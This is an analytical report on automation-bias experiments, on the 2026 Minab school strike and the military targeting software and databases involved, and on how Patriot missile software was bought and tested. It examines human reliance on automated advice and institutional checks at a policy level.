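People also ignore good aids. Researchers call this disuse, or algorithm aversion when someone prefers their own judgement to a computer's despite evidence that the computer does better. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Vincennes as an example, saying that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the answer. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, but the crew's neglect of the civil code and the climb it recorded was disuse.

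### A computer that was sometimes wrong

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran the founding experiments with Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University and NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka described a test of 80 students on a basic flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. When the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge went into the red, the student had to press the correct button. Half the students also had a computer that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the computer might give wrong advice or miss an event, but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

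Each student faced 100 events. The computer failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong recommendation on another six. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

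These students estimated that the computer announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds.

The computer still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 for the others. Students without it did better only on the events where it failed, but the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which appears to report the same experiment, says that people without the computer outperformed people with it. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a reason for alarm about cockpit design.

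Skitka's averages imply that people with the computer gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events than people without it, and about six fewer on the other twelve. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable computer, it would stop helping overall once it failed on about one event in five. An air-defence crew can't count every response equally like this, because a single error of commission may destroy an airliner.

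Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either error. Neither did telling students that they must verify every recommendation, or showing the word "Verify" on the screen beside each one, whether it was good or bad. Only a warning about the two errors and how to avoid them helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 for students who had ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

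The result for pairs is discouraging for anyone who relies on a second person in a Patriot van, though the second student was also doing multiplication problems and the pairs had no training as a team. Skitka wrote that a parallel simulation with two-pilot crews found the same errors.

### When accountability helped

If people err because they hand responsibility to the computer, making them accountable for their decisions should reduce errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* summarised two simulated-flight studies, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made significantly fewer errors.

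It proved harder to make pilots feel accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline-type pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did better, but this came from a post hoc analysis, and a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check more without one causing the other.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reported that imposed accountability had more effect on 52 students in a simulated combat-identification task. Some students had an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time, and others had one that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students made accountable. Wilkins wrote in a thesis on the subject that another experiment, by Skitka,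 Mosier and Burdick in 2000, had shown that accountability improved performance, but thought it unclear whether the older research applied to current automation.

These findings suggest that accountability can help. In the simulated flights, it helped when people felt accountable for how they used the automation while there was still time to check it. Holding the Gettysburg's officers to the order to report IFF failures would be accountability of this kind. A reprimand for a mistaken launch comes too late to make that crew check anything, and its effect on other crews is a separate question.

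### Finding a soldier in a photograph

Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University in Oklahoma, studied automated advice in a task closer to combat. She, Beck and colleagues showed students about 200 photographs of Army land, each for about three-quarters of a second (*A Framework of Automation Use*, US Army Research Laboratory, 2001). About half contained a camouflaged soldier. After each photograph, a "contrast detector" reported whether a soldier was present. Each student knew whether their detector was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time.

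Students misjudged 27 per cent of the photographs when the detector was wrong and 13 per cent when it was right. If the photographs were equally hard in both cases, someone who ignored the detector would have erred about equally often, so the gap roughly measures its influence. At every level of reliability, including 60 per cent, students were more likely to err by following the detector than by ignoring it.

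In related experiments, students gave their own answer before they saw the detector's. After 200 photographs, the experimenters offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen trials, and let students choose whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Even among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81 per cent chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attributed the change from over-reliance to disuse to the order in which the advice arrived. The order may matter, but the students were also making a different decision, because they had to choose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn the reward.

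Armies have a practical interest in both errors. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001) describes devices that soldiers can carry to send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target, where a returned signal identifies a friend. In Kogler's *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), participants used an M16 rifle with an identification aid that worked either every time or 60 per cent of the time. The aid's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets they engaged, but not how many enemies they missed.

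### Advice on aircraft in nine countries

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), political scientist Michael Horowitz and military AI researcher Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an opinion, and in most rounds they could change their answer.

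People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with some background and 16 per cent among those at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn compared this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The result for the top of the scale is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

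### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment with Laura Resnick Samotin and 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They described the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves, cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds with an AI adviser, compared with 9 per cent for civilians. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, and the results were adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

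The cadets did better, but it is hard to attribute this to their training. The civilians took the survey three years earlier, in nine countries. They got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, about what they would get by guessing between two answers, while the cadets got 77 per cent. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The adjustment for practice scores makes this less likely to explain the whole gap, but it can't remove every difference between the groups.

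Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds. This figure is probably much too high, because they counted a participant as averse whenever the advice was right and the participant did not change their answer. The number of rounds they analysed matches nearly all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, so the count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it.

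The experiments measured the effect of bad advice differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | People who received advice | When the advice came | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka's first study | 40 students | During a busy task | Followed 3.92 of 6 wrong recommendations |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | Students | Before they answered | Wrong on 27% of photographs, against 13% with right advice |
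| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | After a first answer | 8.3% of cadets' rounds and 18.2% of civilians' rounds ended in a switch to the wrong answer |

The cadets' rate may have been low partly because they had committed to a judgement before the advice arrived and had nothing else to do. Skitka's students, by contrast, were steering when they received advice. Commanders could ask operators to record a judgement before the computer displays its own, though on a Patriot console the computer's symbol is often the first thing anyone sees.

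The cadet experiment provides little evidence about current AI systems, because the "AI" was a label on advice that the researchers had made right or wrong at random. American forces used very different software against Iran in 2026. It gathered information for senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Some reports alleged that officers relied on it too much, but the experiment can't settle whether they did.

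### Explanations, confidence and time

Kahn and colleagues cited a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt users to question the advice and check it independently. Explanations meant to help people spot bad advice can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The TADMUS display of the 1990s came close to what the review recommended, since it listed the evidence against each possible identity as well as the evidence for it.

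Confidence labels had mixed results. Researchers told participants in the aircraft experiments that their adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with the adviser described as well tested and 4.6 per cent with the other, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues took this as a sign that cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random under both labels, so the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate. The cadets' response was reasonable given what they had been told, but the label did not help them. The experiments also did not try attaching a score to each recommendation, which differs from a general statement about testing.

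There is less evidence on the effect of time pressure. In the harder rounds of the nine-country study, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice. They had less time in those rounds, but more features were also hidden, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. Dzindolet's students had unlimited time to answer, but the photograph had already disappeared. More time helps only if people can still check something, as the Gettysburg's officers could have done by calling the carrier.

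Training can't correct every cause of these errors. Alberdi et al., writing about alerting systems in health care, argued that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about why users err and lead to ineffective remedies. If an alarm detects 94 of every 100 events, for example, its silence is fairly good evidence that nothing has happened, so it is sensible for a user to treat it that way. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, compared Airbus and Boeing and concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

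### From the laboratory to the command post

The finding that people follow wrong automated cues and miss events the automation does not announce probably applies to military crews, since it appeared with students and pilots on different tasks, but the error rates do not apply. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, so ignoring them was plainly an error. A crew whose only other evidence comes from the same radar has no such reliable check, so accepting a wrong symbol may be reasonable rather than biased.

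Higher stakes could make people rely on automated advice either more or less. Horowitz and Kahn noted earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as decisions grew more serious. But a missile crew that rejects a true warning may die, whereas Dzindolet told her students that both kinds of error were equally serious, and the cadets could earn a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course points.

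The experiments were also short. Skitka's eight flights lasted a little over an hour in total and the cadets' survey took about 12 minutes, while the American and Afghan troops at Kunduz had been fighting for almost four days. Tired people are unlikely to check more than rested people, so the experiments probably understate errors of omission on a long watch.

Real threats are rare, which makes even a good system hard to judge. If a computer mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented figure), it would have produced about four false missile symbols over the 41,000 coalition sorties of 2003, beside the nine real missiles that Patriot units engaged. Almost a third of its missile symbols would have been false, yet an operator might never have seen a false one before. Kahn and colleagues quoted a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias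 errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An experiment in which the aid often fails therefore gives people more practice at doubting it than most crews get.

Expectations can affect whom people shoot even when no computer advises them. In *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task* (Wilson, Head and Helton, 2013), 13 adults with a laser gun faced a person who stepped into a doorway, wearing a cap forwards as a friend or backwards as an enemy. Participants shot 33 per cent of the friends when 89 per cent of the appearances were enemies, but only 1 per cent of the friends when 11 per cent of the appearances were enemies. The Gettysburg's crew had spent the evening expecting missiles before they fired.

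None of these experiments tested the effect of rank. The students who played pilot and co-pilot for Skitka were peers, so nobody had to contradict a captain or doubt a system that headquarters had ordered them to trust. Kahn and colleagues suggested that procedures might require personnel to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted. They attributed the resulting errors to senior leaders rather than operator bias, and proposed testing the idea with teams in a laboratory.

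## The Minab school strike and AI-supported targeting, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American cruise missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. The officers who planned the attack were hurrying to finish a long list of targets, but they did not have to decide within minutes whether a missile was coming at them, as the crew of the Gettysburg did. The school had been there for years, but American records still listed it as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

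The US military began a formal investigation in March. By late November it had not published the report, so much of what is known about the error comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), for which Bloomberg reporters spoke to people who worked on the inquiry.

### Who fired, and how many people died

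The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was at fault, and in July he said he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

Some of the evidence that the United States carried out the strike is public. A Reuters article in The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, reported that an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies had identified the weapon as a type of Tomahawk, though he did not rule out a previously unknown missile. Neither Iran nor Israel was among the countries with similar missiles. On 4 March the US military displayed a map of its strikes with a mark at Minab's location. A week later, a New York Times article in the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), reported that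 a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible.

The law and policy journal Just Security placed the attack between about 10:00 and 10:45, during morning lessons, and counted three strikes on the compound. Bloomberg counted two missiles that hit the school building and its grounds. Both counts could be right if the third strike hit another part of the compound.

Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to 175. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. In Common Dreams' *'A Threat to the Constitution'* (2026), Republican congressman Thomas Massie gave a total of 156, including at least 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state report that relied on Iranian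 state television, put the total at 168, including 123 children aged 7 to 12. The Iranian Mehr News Agency's *Iran's military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* gave 175.

An early report, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), listed 168 students and 14 teachers among the dead, but 168 was probably the total death toll. Later counts put the number of children killed at 120 to 123, so the remaining dispute is mainly about how many adults died.

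### A compound that became a school

The building was apparently part of the Guard's naval compound until about 2013. It was later walled off and given a separate entrance, in 2016 according to ARY News. Bloomberg found from commercial satellite images that the work was complete by 2017.

| Date | The site | American records |
|---|---|---|
| Until about 2013 | Part of the Guard's naval compound | Military facility |
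| 2016 to 2017 | New walls and a separate entrance | Unchanged |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings visible from above | Unchanged |
| 2019 | In use as a school | An analyst logs the changes in a separate tool, and the target database stays the same |
| February 2026 | Lessons under way | Still a Guard facility, and on the list for the first day |

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, this tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop its targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database entry.

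The same article cited a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the walls, the pitch and the markings. The age of the imagery would then be only part of the explanation, because people who expect a naval base may not look closely enough to notice a playground and doubt the label.

The school had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. A planner could have learned of the school from an ordinary internet search, but only if something had prompted the search.

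A commentator writing as dolos suggested in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* how the error could have gone unnoticed. The military gives each foreign facility a number in a worldwide catalogue and can mark several aiming points within one facility. If the whole compound had one number, the school building could have kept its aiming point in a war plan that went unused for years. Dolos presented this as an assumption, and no official has confirmed it. It would explain the initial confusion about why the building was on the target list, which one of the Washington Post's sources described (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Other sources told the Post that officials had taken the building for an arms depot.

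### The old database and the optional check

The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, has been building an automated replacement called MARS, but it is years behind schedule. In 2020, GAO, Congress's auditor, warned of long-standing deficiencies. The Decoder reported that at least two other intelligence databases had never been connected to MIDB, and that in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

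These are latent conditions in James Reason's sense, and the military had encountered a similar one before. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency and the databases meant to catch such errors did not have the embassy's new location. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others. The state of the Syrian data suggests that those penalties did little to improve the upkeep of target records.

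US Central Command (Centcom) used the Defense Intelligence Agency's data to create the coordinates for Minab. Several later checks could have caught the error. Military doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step for the first day of a new campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested formal vetting.

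According to a person quoted by The Intercept (2026), a proper check involves comparing the target with other intelligence, describing it from information as close to real time as possible, and estimating the danger to civilians. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, wrote that reviewers would normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could request a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of old and new satellite images. But a reviewer who had only the outdated file would have seen nothing odd.

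One disputed report, if true, would change how much blame individuals deserve. *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), published in July by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, cites CNN as reporting that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV has an obvious interest in the story, and the warnings may not have concerned this school. If an officer did see a warning on the Minab entry and dismissed it, the case would resemble that of the Vincennes's air-warfare adviser, who had the correct altitude in front of him. If no warning appeared, the officers at the end of the process had much less information to work with.

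### What the Maven Smart System does

Centcom handled its target list in Maven, software made by the American data-analysis company Palantir. The Pentagon has made Maven central to its operations in the past year. The software is named after Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon programme to apply AI to military intelligence.

Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images, radar and reports from human sources, into one picture. A planner can build a strike by clicking and dragging items on a screen. Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for the planner. Maven can also propose targets, help staff rank them, and match each with fuel and munitions. Staff once took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. People involved in the inquiry said that before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes.

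Accounts differ on what the AI did in the war. The Decoder relayed earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources thought that language models were a long way from making targeting decisions, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets; the Minab compound was a known, fixed site.

Much less is public about this target. The inquiry's officials told Bloomberg that Centcom gave priority to the Guard's naval division, and that staff entered the school's site into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets. The site came out among the targets recommended for the first day. No published evidence shows that a language model chose the school or summarised any document about it. The old classification, which people had written and failed to correct, was enough to make the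 building look important.

It would help to know whether Maven displayed, beside the entry, the date of its last review or of the satellite image. Either date would have given officers a reason to hesitate. Without one, a label from the previous decade would have looked current.

### Whether people or software failed

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti attributed it to human error in an article for the news site Semafor. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that analysts had missed changes in satellite imagery and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. In September, the inquiry's officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven.

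These accounts mostly describe different stages. The first explains how a wrong label entered the process and stayed there, and the second explains why nobody removed it later. According to the officials, some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, so they could take an unflagged entry as sound. This would be an error of omission, like those made by the students in Skitka's study.

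Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often develop their own ideas of what such tools do. The officials did not know why Centcom's staff expected warnings. Perhaps nobody had told them otherwise, or perhaps they assumed that a system drawing on 150 sources would compare them.

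How much Maven mattered remains disputed. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search would have revealed the school. This implies that the military used too little automated checking. People could still have relied too much on the software by assuming it performed checks that it did not. Albergotti also cited the risk that reviewers would not keep up with a system that compiles targets faster than before, which would be a reason to fault Maven even if people had supplied all its data.

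Dolos thought it much more likely that the military had failed in "the old-fashioned way", and the Belgrade bombing shows that such failures were possible. The school might have been on the target list even without Maven. Only the unpublished report could begin to establish whether planners would still have reached it on the first day, and whether a slower process would have given someone time to notice the playground. Its investigators can find out what staff believed about the software, but they will have more trouble showing that the same staff would have checked more carefully without it.

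The sources also had interests of their own. Semafor's sources spoke before the inquiry had finished, and Palantir has a product to defend. Pentagon officials may find it easier to criticise software and staffing cuts than their colleagues' work.

### Five hundred hours of checking

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If one person who had not helped prepare a target spent 30 minutes comparing its file with recent images and public information, checking 1,000 targets would take about 500 person-hours, or 50 people working ten hours each. A second independent checker for each target would double the figure.

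If the number of staff is fixed, the time for each check falls as the list grows:

minutes per target = (staff × hours worked × 60) ÷ number of targets

The table assumes 50 checkers and ten-hour days. These figures are illustrative, as Centcom has not published its own.

| Targets per day | Minutes for each, with 50 checkers | Checkers needed for 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 5 |
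| 500 | 60 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 150 |

Software that prepares a target list in minutes makes it easy to add targets, but checking a building carefully still takes as long as it did before. Unless commanders add checkers or limit the list, each target gets less attention.

Shorter checks also let more errors through. If, for example, one entry in 100 were out of date, a list of 1,000 would contain ten such entries. A 30-minute check that caught nine in ten would leave one wrong target, while a ten-minute check that caught only half would leave five. Nobody has published the database's error rate. The share of errors a check would catch also depends on what the checker is allowed to see, so a person who spends half an hour rereading the same outdated file may catch nothing.

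Planners could have checked the school in advance, because it was a fixed building on a list they had compiled over years. This makes the pressure of the first day a weaker excuse. Ten analysts working 40 hours a week would need less than two weeks to check 1,000 targets. American forces hit 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war, according to an article in The Atlantic summarised in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). Checking all of those would take the same ten people about four months. That is a modest amount of work for a plan that had been in preparation for years, although they would have to repeat it as the information aged.

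The inquiry's officials said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets. This could explain why a last check was hurried or missing, but not why nobody had acted on the analyst's note in the seven years before.

### From the Kabul strike to a staff of one

One group in the military had the job of asking about civilians. It grew out of another wrong engagement.

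On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The operators had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours and mistaken him for a militant preparing a bombing. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law. That December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to discipline no one.

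In August 2022 US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to prevent and respond to civilian harm. The Pentagon set up a centre to study the problem and placed specialists in its commands. The specialists mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, estimated how many non-combatants were there, and looked for ways to strike with less risk to them. Commanders did not have to consult the specialists, but doing so had become routine in recent years.

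Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, dismantled most of these units. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut several teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and that Centcom's team went from ten people to one. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. The inquiry's officials attributed this both to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning.

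At 30 minutes a target, ten people working 12-hour days would have needed just over four days to review 1,000 targets, and one person would have needed six weeks. The larger team could have checked the whole list with a few days' notice, but not on the eve of the war. Even then, its members might have missed the school if they had worked only from the official database, and the officials themselves were unsure whether a review would have raised questions about the site. Still, someone assigned to map the civilian surroundings would probably have opened a recent image or searched for nearby schools, and the written record does not show anyone else doing so.

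After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon hired people to do the checks that had been missing, although the case is sometimes cited as proof that an army that punishes nobody learns nothing. It then removed most of them, so the Minab strike is poor evidence against the reform. The strike is better evidence that a reform made of staff positions can disappear much faster than it was built, since undoing this one did not require rewriting software or retraining a fleet.

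Loading the no-strike list before take-off, the remedy after Kunduz, would have helped in Minab only if someone had first added the school to the list.

### The unpublished report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, officials told Bloomberg. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom and ordered the investigation, promised Congress transparency in May. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The same month, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the first of several formal demands for the investigation's findings.

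By September, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* also included the Pentagon's reply that the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, 72news.ru, still drawing on The Atlantic, noted that the government had not given a cause for the strike. By early December, there was no news of the report's release.

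The House version of the annual defence policy bill includes a provision by Representative Sara Jacobs that would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report on the strike within 30 days of its completion. The Senate's draft also calls for the release of this and other reports on civilian harm. The House passed its bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest at the war, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November.

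Jacobs's provision has a gap because the 30 days begin only when the investigation is complete, and the Pentagon maintains that it is not. A report that officials regard as nearly finished could stay unfinished indefinitely. The House provision would also send the report to a committee rather than to the public or the families in Minab.

The dispute over responsibility has moved up the chain of command. In September investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. They concluded that it had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Their 18-page report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* noted, and reasonable grounds are a lower standard than proof at a trial. Their position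 still differs sharply from Central Command's after Kunduz, when it typically reserved the term "war crime" for intentional acts. Iran's vice president for legal affairs said in November that Iran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries.

Massie's impeachment resolution against Hegseth aimed at the same level. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Says Trump Ordered All Military Operations* reported that its fourth article linked the strike to his cuts in civilian-harm staff and his removal of senior military lawyers, but did not allege that he had ordered an attack on a school. Hegseth said the operations had been lawful and denied that American forces targeted civilians. CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* reported that the House voted 211 to 204 on 10 November to send the resolution to a committee, effectively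 killing it. Democrats, who backed the resolution, take control of both chambers in January and could then revive the charge and demand the report themselves.

Johnston's substitution test asks whether someone else in the same position would have done the same thing, and it helps explain why attention has moved away from the people who fired. A Tomahawk crew receives coordinates and cannot see what stands on them, so any other crew would have launched. For the officers who prepared the target, the answer depends on what their screens showed and whether colleagues normally asked for vetting, and the public knows neither. The test is hardest to apply to decisions such as Hegseth's to cut a review team from ten to one, because there are few comparable officials to ask. But he made that decision without time pressure, and it can be judged by the foreseeable effects of having fewer people check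 more targets.

### Repairs since February

Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The Pentagon has announced a programme for AI agents. Some targeting experts want a system that automatically checks targets against public services such as Google Maps and passes doubtful cases to a person.

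Such a comparison would have suited Minab, where the school was on the internet but not in the database. It would help less with a site that had no public trace, or a building whose use had changed the week before. It could also strengthen the belief, which seems to have done harm in February, that an entry without a flag is safe. The Pentagon could measure this by planting outdated entries in an exercise and counting how many the software flags and how many of the rest the staff find, but it has published no such test.

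Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that did not verify its intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs, and new software alone would not replace them.

American strikes have killed civilians in Iran since the Minab strike. One on 1 September killed five people at and near a wedding in the port of Kuhestak. The stated target was a communications tower. Vice President JD Vance promised that the government would investigate, but Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* found no sign that it had. The strike does not show that the Minab error has recurred, because a wedding near a communications tower is a different problem from a school with an outdated label.

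The 2019 note about the changes at Minab never reached the Defense Intelligence Agency's database. The error could recur as long as a correction in one system does not reach the other. When Bloomberg asked the agency about the flaws in MIDB and the delay of MARS, a spokesperson described its analysts' work as thorough.

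## How military software is bought, tested and repaired

The 2019 note about the school in Minab stayed for seven years in a tool that did not send data to the target database. Faults in weapons can last as long for a similar reason. The people who find them often have neither the authority nor the money to fix them. The best-documented case is the Patriot missile system.

### One weakness from requirement to update

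The table draws on Hawley's 2007 review of Patriot's history. It follows two problems through the Army's buying process: the computer misclassified aircraft, and crews had difficulty catching the errors.

| Stage | Who could act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Combat developers, who define what soldiers need | Developers expected automation to remove many human errors and reduce training |
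| Contract and design | The programme manager, who controls the budget, and the main contractor | They looked for technical cures for misclassification and did not fully fix it |
| Operational test | Army testers | Tests exposed misclassification, but nobody tested whether crews could compensate for it |
| Release to units | Officials who approve new equipment | In 2006 the request for approval mostly ignored the crews' difficulties |
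| Fault report and update | The programme manager for software, other commands for training | Only the programme manager had to respond |

The last row explains much of the problem. When a test exposed a software fault, the programme manager had to submit a "get well" plan before the Army would release the system, and an independent evaluator monitored progress. When a test exposed poor training, the evaluator could only inform the commands that ran the Army's schools and trained its units. Those commands did not have to reply, and apparently only the Army's operations staff could order them to act. The programme manager, who could pay for new code, therefore had no authority to lengthen a training course.

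Hawley's team also came under "enormous pressure" in 2006 to support a conditional release, which would send the new software to units with a promise to fix it later. The Army had not yet acted on similar problems found in earlier tests and in the war.

### Twenty years of human-factors reviews

Human-systems integration is the part of weapons development that fits equipment, crew size and training to human abilities. In the mid-1980s, after Patriot had entered service, the Army made it a formal requirement under a programme called MANPRINT. The regulation divided the work among specialities such as human factors engineering, staffing, training and safety. In 2022 the Defense Department issued DoD Instruction 5000.95, which covers human-systems integration for all the services.

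Near the end of the 2006 software test, the officer who represented Patriot's users asked how the Army could have done this work for more than 20 years and missed what Hawley's team was finding. The team went back through the available assessments and test reports and found that the early reviewers had checked controls, displays and symbols against a military design standard and collected opinions from experienced users. Those methods were adequate while Patriot was only one step more advanced than the missile system it replaced, but reviewers kept using them as the computer took over more of the work and crews became its supervisors.

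Many of the problems that contributed to the 2003 shootdowns had begun to appear in earlier tests. Reviewers raised no alarm, and others usually dismissed the problems as isolated training issues to fix later, but most were never fixed. The documents did not discuss whether crews could still supervise the system effectively or how much expertise they needed. They also did not mention the Vincennes accident, which specialists had discussed widely.

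This complicates the usual account, in which managers ignored the experts. Hawley had written about the problem in 1994, but before 2003 the warning did not reach the formal assessments, where officials might have had to answer it. He blamed the division into specialities. The regulation endorsed integration but created no mechanism for it, so nobody was responsible for a problem that involved automation, staffing and training at once. His finding is credible partly because it reflects badly on his own profession. However, it rests on surviving documents, so it would not include warnings given only in meetings.

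The warning was explicit after 2004, but the changes Hawley wanted to courses and careers were hindered by separate budgets, the policies of several commands, and habits that his team had no power to change.

Frequent changes of post made it harder to keep the project going. General Vane, who had asked for the study in 2004, left Fort Bliss for another assignment before late summer 2005. The researchers had to brief his successor, who asked them to continue for at least another year. The project depended on the interest of whoever held the post.

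### What tests leave out

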